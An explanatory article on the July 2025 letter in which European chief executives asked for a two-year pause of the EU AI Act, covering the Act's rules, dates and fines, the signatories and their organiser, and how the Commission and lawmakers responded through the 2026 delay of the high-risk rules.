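# The 2025 letter from European chief executives asking for a two-year pause of the EU AI Act

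## The AI Act and its timetable in July 2025

On 3 July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the EU's AI Act (Kroet, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, 2025). The Commission refused the next day. In July 2026 the EU postponed one part of what the executives wanted paused, the rules for high-risk AI systems, by 12 to 16 months, but the rules for general-purpose AI models stayed on schedule.

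The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but none of its rules applied immediately. Lawmakers had scheduled them to take effect in stages over the following three years, and only the first batch applied when the executives wrote their letter.

### What the Act regulates

A company's obligations under the Act depend mostly on what its AI system is for and how much harm the system could do in that use. Most systems, such as spam filters, carry no obligations. The European Commission estimated while preparing its proposal that 85% would face none.

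At the other extreme, the Act prohibited eight practices in July 2025 (lawmakers added a ninth in 2026, aimed at "nudification" apps). The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases among the prohibited practices. A call centre, for example, may not use software to read its employees' emotions from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

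The Act allows high-risk systems on conditions, and most of the argument over a pause concerns them. A system can be high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement, and names specific uses within each, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's creditworthiness. A system must match a listed use, so a program that plans shifts at a police station is not high-risk merely because police use it. Annex I lists older EU laws on product safety. AI that is itself a product under those laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety check, as with an AI safety component in a surgical robot.

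Some systems are subject only to transparency rules. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language model behind ChatGPT, fall outside these risk levels because the levels apply to systems. A model becomes part of a system only when other components, such as a user interface, are added. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation, pass information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also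 test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do.

The law refers throughout to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses a system in its own work. If a software firm sells a CV-sorting tool to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The firm has most of the obligations. The chain's main duty is to have the tool supervised by people with the competence and authority to overrule it.

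The rules for general-purpose models bind only providers. An employer that buys chatbot licences for its staff has no duties under them, though a company that builds someone else's model into its own product may take on duties for the resulting system. A large manufacturer can easily be a deployer in its personnel department and a provider on its assembly line. In Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), the lawyer Nils Rauer thought even defining their role was a challenge for businesses.

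### How a company shows that a high-risk system complies

Before the firm with the CV-sorting tool can sell it in the EU, it has to meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. The firm needs a process for finding and reducing risks, training data of adequate quality, technical documentation, and instructions for deployers. The tool must keep automatic logs, let people oversee it, and be sufficiently accurate, robust and cybersecure. The firm also needs a quality management system, with written procedures and named responsibilities.

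These requirements are general: the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, for instance, but gives no figure or way to measure it. Engineers get that detail from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI dates from June 2021. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects for them to cover, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and conformity assessment. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but do not draft the standards. They check each finished standard against the Act, and if it passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

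That reference creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply until an authority proves otherwise. The presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, a law firm's copy of the provision. Companies don't have to use the standards, but one that doesn't must make the whole case for its system itself. An existing international standard may not help much, because the Commission considers ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, out of line with the quality management that the Act requires. None of the harmonised standards was ready in July 2025, but the Act allows the Commission, under certain conditions, to adopt its own "common specifications" as a fallback.

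The next step is the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements. For most Annex III systems, including the CV-sorting tool, the provider carries out this check itself. But the provider of a biometric system that has not followed harmonised standards in full must use a notified body, an independent testing organisation vetted by a national authority. A missing standard can therefore leave such a provider without legal certainty and may also mean a wait for assessment. For an Annex I product, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product-safety law, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. The 2026 amendments, which the Future of Life Institute published as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept this principle.

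If the system passes, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking also used on toys and kettles, and in most cases registers the system in an EU database. The provider keeps the documentation for ten years. Substantially modifying the system can require a new assessment.

Each member state has to appoint one authority to vet the notified bodies and another to police the market, and a company must be able to prove conformity when an authority has good reason to ask. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models instead. A provider's readiness for the high-risk rules therefore depends partly on people it does not control, who have to write the standards, staff the notified bodies and set up the authorities.

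### The calendar and the fines

Under the original wording of Article 113, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, though some provisions apply earlier or later.

| Date | Rules that start to apply | Position on 3 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; definitions; staff training in AI ("AI literacy") | Applying for five months |
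| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose AI models; notified bodies; governance; most penalties | 30 days away |
| 2 August 2026 | Annex III high-risk systems; transparency duties; most other rules | 13 months away |
| 2 August 2027 | Annex I high-risk systems | 25 months away |

The Act was less abrupt than the table makes it look, because its deadlines for general-purpose models and high-risk systems came with relief for products already on sale. General-purpose models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 had until 2 August 2027 to comply. High-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026 would come under the new rules only if their design changed significantly from that date. Those for public authorities instead had a final deadline of 2 August 2030, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024). The bans applied to both old and new systems.

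The penalties due to take effect in August 2025 did not include the Commission's power under Article 101 to fine providers of general-purpose models, which would start a year later. A company launching a new general-purpose model in autumn 2025 would therefore have legal obligations from the first day, but the Commission could not fine it until August 2026.

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) puts the maximum for most other breaches, including those of the high-risk rules, at €15 million or 3%, and the European Commission's *Article 101* gives the same maximum for providers of general-purpose models. The maximum for giving false information to the authorities is €7.5 million or 1%, according to INNOQ's *Article 99*, a plain-language summary.

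In the two upper tiers, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million, so it sets the maximum fine for companies the size of ASML. A group with €10 billion in sales could face up to €300 million for a breach of the high-risk rules. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is whichever amount is lower, so a firm with sales of €20 million could face up to €600,000 for the same breach. No authority could impose any of these fines on 3 July 2025, because the chapter on penalties did not apply until August.

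### Who can move the dates

The Commission was the natural recipient of a letter asking for a pause because it proposed the AI Act and enforces part of it, but it cannot grant a pause alone. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member state governments, adopted the Act together, including its dates. To change those dates, the Commission has to propose an amending law, and Parliament and the Council have to agree on it, with any changes they choose to make. The executives accordingly urged the Commission "to propose" a clock-stop in their letter, which is on the website of the EU AI Champions Initiative, the business group behind it.

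The Commission can adjust some parts of the Act without a new law, such as the list of high-risk uses in Annex III and the computing threshold above which a model is presumed to carry systemic risk, but it cannot change the application dates this way. It had faced the same limit a few months earlier with two other laws. In its explanatory memorandum from that February, copied in EU Monitor's *COM(2025)80* (2025), it wrote that proposing new dates was the only way to delay the old ones. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier gave the same reason when he rejected the pause in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), saying that the deadlines were set in a legal text and that the Commission's job was to enforce it. He was right about the Commission's powers, but the Commission was still free to propose new dates.

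### The precedent in sustainability law

The February memorandum belonged to the law known in Brussels as "stop the clock", which gave the executives' request its name. Two EU directives of 2022 and 2024 required large companies to report on their environmental and social impact and to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. On 26 February 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify both. It put the delay to their requirements into a separate, very short proposal, which could pass while lawmakers debated the simplification.

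The result, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/794* (2025), changes almost nothing except dates. Large companies that were due to report for the first time on the financial year 2025 got two more years, as did smaller listed companies due to start with 2026. Listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees were already reporting on 2024 and still had to report. Member states got an extra year, until July 2027, to write the supply-chain duties into national law, and the first group of companies got an extra year, until July 2028, to comply. Lawmakers said they delayed reporting so that companies would not run up "unnecessary and avoidable costs" preparing for the old rules when simpler ones were on the way.

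Parliament approved the text on 3 April and the Council on 14 April, 47 days after the Commission had proposed it. The AI Act had taken more than three years. According to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a note from the week before the final vote, Parliament adopted the Commission's proposal with only linguistic corrections, and the member states had already agreed on the same position, so Parliament and the Council had nothing to negotiate. On grounds of urgency, the Council also waived the eight weeks that national parliaments normally have to examine a draft, which is longer than the whole procedure took.

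The idea of delaying the AI Act was circulating before the executives took it up. Pinsent Masons reported that the Polish government had presented proposals to the Council earlier that summer that included possible stop-the-clock laws for digital rules, including the AI Act's enforcement provisions, modelled on the approach taken for sustainability rules.

The parallel with the delay of the sustainability rules was imperfect. In February 2025 the Commission published its proposed simpler sustainability rules together with the delay, so companies could read them. In July its plans for simplifying digital law were still months from publication, so a pause of the AI Act would have allowed time for changes that nobody had yet seen. The dates were also a problem. A procedure as quick as the sustainability one would have left ample time to delay the high-risk rules, which were 13 months away, but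 it would have been too slow for the rules on general-purpose models. If the Commission had made a proposal on the day of the letter, and Parliament and the Council had moved as fast as they did on the sustainability delay, they would have adopted it on 19 August 2025, 17 days after the general-purpose rules began to apply.

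## What the letter asked for and who signed it

The executives addressed their letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and to three commissioners whose work involved the AI Act: Henna Virkkunen, Stéphane Séjourné and Valdis Dombrovskis. The letter is about 600 words long. The EU AI Champions Initiative still had it online in July 2026, with a longer list of signatories than journalists saw on the first day.

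### The argument

The executives began by praising Europe for having long balanced regulation against innovation. They said the balance matters especially for AI, which they expected to transform whole industries as steam power and the internet had done. They linked this to the weak competitiveness that Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had described in a 2024 report for the Commission. They then complained that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" EU rules were upsetting the balance, which endangered European AI developers and made it harder for companies in every industry to use AI on the scale that global competition demands.

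The executives gave two reasons for a delay, without clearly separating them. The first was that officials and standards bodies were still working on the guidelines and standards. The Commission had also not yet released the voluntary Code of Practice, which was meant to show providers of general-purpose models how to comply, although those providers' obligations would start in 30 days. The second was that a pause would leave time to simplify the AI Act before companies had to follow it. The Commission had announced a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to its digital laws, and a "digital fitness check" of how those laws work together.

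These reasons support different kinds of pause. If the problem is missing standards, the rules could take effect unchanged a set time after the standards are published. Finished standards would not fix problems with the content of the rules. The executives asked for a fixed two years and did not explain why they chose that length. It matches the delay for companies new to reporting under the sustainability directive, but the executives did not mention that law.

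The letter's request for "clear and predictable rules" is also in some tension with its request for new dates a month before a deadline. A pause would make the law less predictable for a company that had already paid for its preparations. The executives could reply that nobody can predict much from a requirement without a standard. That reply is fair for high-risk systems but weaker for general-purpose models, whose providers could use the Code of Practice, published a week after the letter, instead of harmonised standards.

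### The scope of the pause

The executives named the obligations for general-purpose models, which a two-year pause would have moved to August 2027, and those for high-risk systems, which would have moved to August 2028. The letter does not mention that Annex I products, such as medical devices, already had a later deadline of August 2027, so it is unclear whether theirs would have moved to 2029. The executives also wrote "e.g." before "high-risk AI systems", which leaves open whether they wanted to pause other duties due in August 2026, such as labelling deepfakes.

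The signatories asked the Commission to pause the Act "before key obligations enter into force". They did not ask for repeal, and their request did not cover the prohibitions, which were already in force. They said they were committed to trustworthy AI and accepted that it needs regulation. In RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*, James Blackman concluded that they agreed with the law's principles and objected only to the mechanics.

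The July 2025 letter asked for a two-year pause but didn't specify how the executives wanted the AI Act to change. "Simplification" could mean clearer wording or fewer duties, and the executives said they had "detailed proposals" without including any in the letter.

The letter also contains no data. The executives gave no compliance cost, named no law that overlaps with the AI Act and described no product that a company had dropped or delayed. Their only figure was that they employ "hundreds of thousands" of people. Open letters are often like this, but it means that the support for their claims has to come from elsewhere. Five of the claims are specific enough to check, at least in part:

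- The guidelines and standards that companies needed were not ready. Official records can settle this.
- The rules are unclear and overlap. The legal texts can show where.
- The rules threaten European AI developers and hold back the use of AI in other industries. Cost estimates, surveys and investment figures bear on this, though they rarely separate the AI Act from other causes.
- Companies needed more time for "reasonable implementation". The general-purpose rules did start in August 2025, so there is experience to go on.
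- A postponement would send investors "a strong signal". This is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe the investment that would have followed a two-year pause.

### How many people signed

News reports differed from the first day on how many people had signed the letter. AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) reported 46 executives. The Financial Times reported that the chief executives of 44 companies had signed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025). DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, reported 49 business leaders.

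Reported counts of the signatories differ mostly because some include associations as well as companies. The list that RCR Wireless printed in early July has 50 entries, including the organiser and three associations (the European AI Forum, the German AI Association and the German Startup Association). The other 46 are companies, which matches AFP's figure, and adding the three associations gives DIGIT's 49. Nothing in the list explains the figure of 44, which may come from an earlier version. heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* also gives 46 but describes them as "companies, forums and associations", which doesn't match the list, where the 46 are all companies.

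By July 2026 the organiser's page listed 58 names. The eight additions are six companies (Autone, Circus, CM.com, Freepik, Photoroom and TNG Technology Consulting) and two more associations, the Dutch Startup Association and ASD, which represents the aerospace and defence industries. The total is 52 companies, five associations and the organiser. An association counts as one name however many members it has, and its signature does not show that every member agreed.

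"Chief executives" is a loose description. Daniel Krauss signed a similar letter in 2023 as chief technology officer of the coach company Flix, and Maurice Lévy signed it as chairman of the advertising group Publicis.

Kroet mistakenly named Siemens among the companies behind the letter. The organiser's list instead includes Siemens Energy, a separate listed company. The head of Siemens did not sign, and soon criticised the idea of only pausing the Act. SAP, Europe's largest software company, did not sign either, and RCR Wireless noted that no telecoms operator had signed.

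### What the signatories do

The signatories include an aircraft maker, a sugar producer and a publisher of jigsaw puzzles, and the AI Act affects them in very different ways. The table sorts some of them by their likely main role.

| Likely main role | Examples among the signatories | Rules of most concern, with their original date |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of general-purpose models | Mistral (language models), Black Forest Labs (image models) | General-purpose rules, August 2025 |
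| Provider of software in an Annex III area | Personio (personnel management), Brainly (education) | High-risk rules, August 2026, if a product matches a listed use |
| Maker of regulated products | Philips (medical devices), Mercedes-Benz (cars) | Annex I rules, August 2027 |
| Mainly deployer | Carrefour (supermarkets), BNP Paribas (banking) | Deployers' duties, August 2026 |

The sorting is rough because one company can have both roles, as BNP Paribas would if it built its own software to score borrowers. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, may belong in the top row, depending on how wide a range of tasks its models can do.

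The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, because the safety laws for these products are listed in a separate part of Annex I. Lawmakers must instead take the requirements into account when they write future vehicle or aviation rules. A two-year pause would therefore have done less for Mercedes-Benz cars or Airbus aircraft than for a Philips scanner, although Mercedes-Benz and Airbus may also use high-risk software to recruit staff.

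Few of the 52 companies develop general-purpose models, and only Mistral and Black Forest Labs clearly do so as their main business. The rules for these models bind only their providers, but other companies, including a supermarket chain, also wanted them paused. Hugo Weber, head of corporate affairs at Mirakl, a French maker of e-commerce software whose chief signed the letter, gave one reason in Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). Mirakl builds on other companies' models, and Weber argued that if OpenAI or Anthropic withdrew from the EU because of the rules, European customers would lose access to the best models and become less efficient. Mirakl has a real interest in avoiding this, but neither company had withdrawn.

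Weber told Sifted that Mirakl was "comfortable with 90% of the AI Act" but had two main objections. One was that regulators in the 27 member states interpret the Act differently, which is expensive for a company without a technology giant's legal budget. The other concerned the line between deployers and providers. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all the obligations that follow, and Weber said that nobody could define a substantial modification. The Act does define it, roughly as a change that the original provider did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. But a software team still has to decide whether retraining a model on a customer's data counts as one, and in July 2025 the Commission had not yet published guidelines on the point.

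Weber's complaint is more useful than anything in the letter because Weber identifies a specific provision and a cost. It also points to a narrower remedy than the pause requested in the letter, which Mirakl's chief signed. Guidance on modification and closer coordination between regulators would meet both objections, and neither requires a two-year pause of the rules for general-purpose models.

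### The organiser and its investments

The EU AI Champions Initiative began in February 2025 at the international AI Action Summit in Paris. According to BeBeez (2025), an Italian news site on private investment, its organisers called for simpler AI regulation and announced that 20 investors planned to put €150 billion into European AI over five years. Early backers included Deutsche Bank, the defence company Helsing and the music service Spotify, none of which is on the list of signatories. The initiative claims the support of more than 110 organisations, so at most about half of them signed the letter, and we cannot infer a company's view of the pause from its membership.

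General Catalyst, a US venture-capital firm, leads the initiative and announced it on its website in *Launching the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’ to Unlock Europe’s Full Potential* (2025). Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, who heads the firm's European business, told TechCrunch at the time that the initiative would talk to the Commission about "how we can de-regulate". "De-regulate" is blunter than "simplification" and suggests what the organiser wanted to happen during a pause, though it doesn't show that Carrefour or Philips wanted the same.

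General Catalyst also has money in several of the signatory companies:

- **Mistral.** Zu Fürstenberg was a member of its board in November 2024, according to Lewin (2024), in *General Catalyst partner and Helsing, Mistral board member Jeannette zu Fürstenberg*. The firm invested again in September 2026, in a round that valued Mistral at €21 billion, as its lawyers announced in Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z on Mistral AI’s €3 Billion Series D Funding Round* (2026).
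- **Black Forest Labs.** General Catalyst took part in its $31 million seed round in 2024, BeBeez reported.
- **Parloa**, which makes AI agents for customer service. General Catalyst names it as one of the companies it has backed.
- **Personio.** Zu Fürstenberg lists it among her early investments in General Catalyst's *Jeannette zu Fürstenberg*, a profile on the firm's website.

There may be more, since the firm has invested in about 90 companies in Europe, by Sifted's count. These four include both signatories that the general-purpose rules most clearly apply to. A pause would have spared them legal obligations for two years, and their investor was running the campaign for it.

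The web page with the letter also names General Catalyst as the initiative's leader. But the list of signatories identifies zu Fürstenberg only as "EU AI Champions", and the letter is written on behalf of "leaders of European companies". In 2023 she had signed as a partner of La Famiglia, the Berlin investment firm that later merged with General Catalyst. A reader who saw only the letter would not have learned that an American investor in Mistral had organised it. The investor's role is a reason to want independent evidence for the letter's claims, but it doesn't suggest that they are false or explain why Südzucker signed.

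### The 2023 letter

*Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'* (Shin, 2023) reported that more than 150 executives wrote to the EU institutions about the draft AI Act on 30 June 2023. Twenty people on the 2025 list had also signed the 2023 letter, including Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Alexandre Bompard of Carrefour and zu Fürstenberg.

The earlier letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, attacked the content of the draft. The European Parliament had just voted to regulate foundation models (roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models) regardless of how they were used. The executives warned that such rules would drive companies abroad and deter investors. They wanted the law to set only broad principles, with a body of experts working out the details and adapting them as the technology changed.

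The final Act was not far from the general law the executives had asked for. Its duties for general-purpose models are fairly short and general, and experts appointed by the Commission drafted the details in the Code of Practice. This approach caused delay, and the experts were still working when the duties were about to begin. In 2025 some of the same executives complained that the details were missing.

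In 2023 the signatories also named some requirements that "must be enforced", including safety testing before the release of new models. The Act requires testing for the most powerful models, and the pause they requested in 2025 would have delayed that requirement until August 2027. The 2025 letter offers no interim arrangement, even for duties that the 2023 signatories had thought necessary. The signatories could still say that they objected only to how the Act imposes testing.

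Mistral was already opposing the Act's rules on general-purpose models during the drafting, two years before Mensch signed the 2025 letter. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, believes that Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" by persuading the French and German governments to press for weaker rules. This is the group's judgement of what decided the negotiations, but the timing shows that Mistral's opposition cannot have started with the late Code, which it went on to sign.

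### Other appeals in the summer of 2025

American business groups had been asking for a delay for weeks before the executives did. On 6 June, Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, endorsed Poland's stop-the-clock idea. Unlike the executives, they quoted figures for the cost of compliance, and they were open about their interest: most general-purpose models are American, and they thought the Act penalised the developers. On 26 June the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body whose members include Google and Meta, asked EU leaders to stop the clock until the necessary standards were ready.

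Start-ups followed with a letter on 30 June. Johannes Schildt, the founder of the Swedish health company Kry, began drafting it after Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause, and gathered close to 30 signatures within days, according to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). The signatories included founders and managers of Lovable, Synthesia and Legora, another company in General Catalyst's portfolio. MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025) summarised their demand as a pause until there was legal clarity.

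The start-ups argued partly that the rules would hurt them more than big companies. Julia Elf, who co-founded Schildt's new venture, told Sifted that "the bigger players will probably be fine" because they can afford lawyers, while small firms might move away or lose investors. If Elf is right, Airbus and TotalEnergies needed a pause much less than the start-ups did, and relief for small firms alone would have dealt with the worst of the problem. The executives, however, asked for simpler rules for companies of every size.

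The letter of 3 July added little to the arguments already in circulation, but it mattered because of who signed it. Until then, heise online observed, the lobbying against the Act had come mainly from large American technology companies. Now the heads of well-known European manufacturers, banks and retailers were making the same request. The Commission could not dismiss it as foreign pressure, but still refused it.

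### Siemens and SAP

Ten days after the letter, the German newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung published an interview with Roland Busch of Siemens and Christian Klein of SAP, who both wanted the EU to rewrite its rules. Busch called the AI Act a key reason Europe was lagging and described the Data Act, an EU law on access to data from connected products, as "toxic" for digital business. Klein warned against copying America's enormous spending on data centres. Both thought that changing the data rules should come first and that a lack of computing capacity was not holding Europe back.

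Busch also explained why he had declined to sign a letter asking for a delay, but reports differ on which letter it was. Reuters's *Siemens and SAP call for EU to revise its AI regulations* (Revill, 2025) describes it as one from several companies including Alphabet and Meta, and Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* repeats this. Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* mentions the 46 European executives but connects Busch's refusal with a letter from Google and Meta. The fullest account of what Busch said is in osna.fm's *EU AI Rules Need a Reboot, Say Tech Giants*, which identifies the letter only as a recent one by "various industry representatives" who wanted a temporary halt.

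Busch probably meant the executives' letter. It was recent and prominent, and he was an obvious person to ask about it because he had signed the 2023 letter. However, neither Alphabet nor Meta signed the executives' letter, so either Reuters confused it with another appeal or Busch meant a different one.

In every version, Busch's reason is that the proposal did not go far enough. Busch thought a pause was useless if the same law came back afterwards, and wanted the time used to change its substance. This criticism of the executives' letter is only half fair, because they did ask for simplification during the pause. But they were exact about the pause and vague about the changes, which mattered more to Busch. Siemens was not against pauses as such, and had itself asked for a moratorium on the AI Act, the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products,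 in its *10 Punkte-Plan „Industrie der Zukunft“*, a set of recommendations for the German parliamentary term from 2025 to 2029.

In April 2026, Busch said Siemens would direct most of a €1 billion investment in industrial AI to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden, according to The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026). This claim is larger and more specific than any in the 2025 letter. But it came from a chief executive who was trying to change the law at the time, and it doesn't show how much Siemens would have invested in Europe under other rules.

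The two camps had joined forces by the 2026 negotiations on amending the Act. The heads of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, who had all signed the request for a pause, published an open letter during the talks with Busch, Klein and the heads of Ericsson and Nokia. They demanded a radical simplification of digital rules and an end to duplicate requirements for AI in industry, according to heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*. Germany's TÜV Association, whose members test products for a living, warned that replacing the common rules for industrial AI with separate laws for each sector would create a new patchwork.

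## How the Commission and lawmakers answered

Less than five months after refusing a pause, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk rules. In June 2026, Parliament and the Council adopted a delay on somewhat different terms.

### The refusal of 4 July 2025

At the European Commission's midday briefing on 4 July, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the Commission would give a yes or no to the businesses and member states that wanted to stop the clock. Spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered that there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, because the deadlines were part of a law that the Commission had to enforce. He added that the Commission was setting up a service desk for companies with questions about the Act, and that it was willing to discuss when signatories would have to start following the Code of Practice, possibly not before the end of 2025. The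 Commission also planned an omnibus later in the year to simplify digital rules.

Despite this refusal, the Commission left open the possibility of a delay. Another reporter asked Regnier about an interview that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy, had given Politico earlier that week. According to the reporter, Virkkunen had said that the Commission would decide on a clock-stop the following month, depending on the progress of the standards, and that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were finished. Regnier said he would of course confirm what the vice-president had said, and that the standards would be ready "when they will be ready". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a different Commission spokesperson had told Euractiv that "all options remain open" for the omnibus.

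Regnier was describing the law as it stood, while Virkkunen was describing a change that the Commission might propose. It was already too late to stop the general-purpose rules, but on 4 July the date of the high-risk rules still appeared to be open.

### From refusal to proposal

Some governments had wanted a delay before the executives did. The IAPP reported that Poland raised a possible pause at a meeting of EU telecoms ministers on 5 June 2025, and that the Czech Republic called for a delay of at least two years. Foo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*, also listed "several EU countries" among those pressing for a pause. The Commission was therefore refusing governments as well as companies, and it needed those governments' votes in the Council for any amendment it wanted. Members of Parliament were divided. Michael McNamara, an Irish member,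 told an IAPP event that a delay was acceptable but that a long one would make the Act lose the momentum it needed to work.

Mario Draghi joined the calls for a pause on 16 September, in a speech in Brussels a year after publishing the report that the executives had cited. He called the AI Act a source of uncertainty and proposed pausing its next stage, the high-risk rules, until the EU better understood the drawbacks. His request was narrower than the executives' because it did not cover the rules for general-purpose AI, which had taken effect six weeks earlier.

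On the same day the Commission opened a call for evidence on its planned digital package. It ran for four weeks and drew 513 responses, on top of 718 to three consultations in the spring and summer and 106 from a panel of small and medium-sized firms, according to the Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI (2025). Niestadt (2026), in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that several business representatives wanted a new timetable for the high-risk rules, while campaign groups and citizens saw no need for one. Small firms mostly asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law, although start-up founders had argued in June that a pause would help small companies most.

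National leaders added to the pressure at their summit on 23 October by asking the Commission for "further ambitious simplification packages", including one on digital law. Germany submitted a position paper on the AI Act the same day. Yet Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), subtitled "No 'stop-the-clock' for the AI Act", reported on 10 November, less than two weeks before the Commission's draft was due to be published, that it merged several data laws but contained no new dates for the Act.

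On 18 November, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, France and Germany called for a 12-month delay of the high-risk rules. The Commission published its proposal the next day, which included a longer delay. Such a proposal takes more than a day to write, so the Berlin statement more likely supported a decision the Commission had already made than prompted it. Euronews (2025) wrote on the day of the proposal that France and Germany had "already welcomed the AI Act's provisions", probably meaning the proposed changes.

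The US government was also pressing the EU over its digital rules. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance had warned against excessive regulation of AI, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. Neither statement was specifically about the high-risk rules.

### The Commission's conditional delay

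The Commission gave two reasons for changing course. Standards and other support for companies were late, and many member states were late in setting up the authorities that the Act requires. It argued that keeping to August 2026 would raise companies' costs so much that the date was no longer justified. The executives had given the first reason in July but had not mentioned the second.

The Commission proposed tying the start of the rules to its own decision that enough support was available for companies to comply. The rules for Annex III systems, such as recruitment software, would have started six months after that decision, and those for Annex I systems, such as AI in medical devices, 12 months after it. If the decision had come late or not at all, the rules would have started anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

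If the Commission had confirmed on 1 February 2027 that the support was ready, the firm selling a CV-sorting tool would have had to comply from 1 August 2027, and the maker of a medical scanner from 1 February 2028. If the confirmation had come on 1 October 2027, the six-month period would have ended in April 2028, so the software firm would have had to comply from the latest date, 2 December 2027. Confirmation could therefore only bring the rules forward from the latest dates, and for Annex III systems it had to come before 2 June 2027 to make any difference.

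The weak point was the meaning of "support", which the Commission wrote "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications and its own guidelines. The Commission could therefore decide that guidelines were enough and start the six months before a standard was ready. The mechanism did not guarantee, as it appeared to, that no company would have to comply before the standards existed.

The Commission carried out no impact assessment, the study of costs, benefits and alternatives that normally accompanies an important EU proposal. It argued that the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options to compare. Niestadt points out that the Commission's own guidance calls for an assessment whenever it has a choice between options. It had a choice here, because it could have proposed fixed dates, as it had for the sustainability laws nine months earlier. Within four months,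 both Parliament and the Council had chosen fixed dates.

Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, argues that the Commission could have put the new dates into a separate "quick fix" of a single article, which lawmakers might have approved in a couple of months. The Commission had used a separate fix for the sustainability rules, but this time it put the delay in the same proposal as changes to staff training, the supervision of AI systems, registration and the use of sensitive personal data. Lawmakers who agreed on the dates could therefore still disagree on the other changes as the old deadline of 2 August 2026 approached.

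### Why lawmakers chose fixed dates

Industry groups disagreed about what should trigger the start of the rules. The small-business association SMEunited wanted the start to depend on standards and official guidance, and two telecoms associations asked for a full year after the standards were in place, according to Niestadt. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had called for a pause before the executives did, preferred fixed dates. It proposed the two dates that the Commission had set as the latest on which the rules could start to apply.

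The German AI Association (2026) also objected that the trigger "introduces new uncertainty" because companies could not plan around it. The association had signed the executives' letter, and its complaint fit the letter's request for a fixed two years. Under the trigger, a software firm would have had six months' notice to comply, starting at a time that depended on committees and officials.

Member states made the same case in private. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of governments' remarks from February, Denmark welcomed "definitive deadlines" and said extending them should remain the main aim of the omnibus. Ireland called a fixed timetable essential for legal certainty. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* gives as the reason for a delay that key standards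 might not be available in August 2026. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which carries a later announcement, gives "predictability and legal certainty" as the reason for fixing the delay's length.

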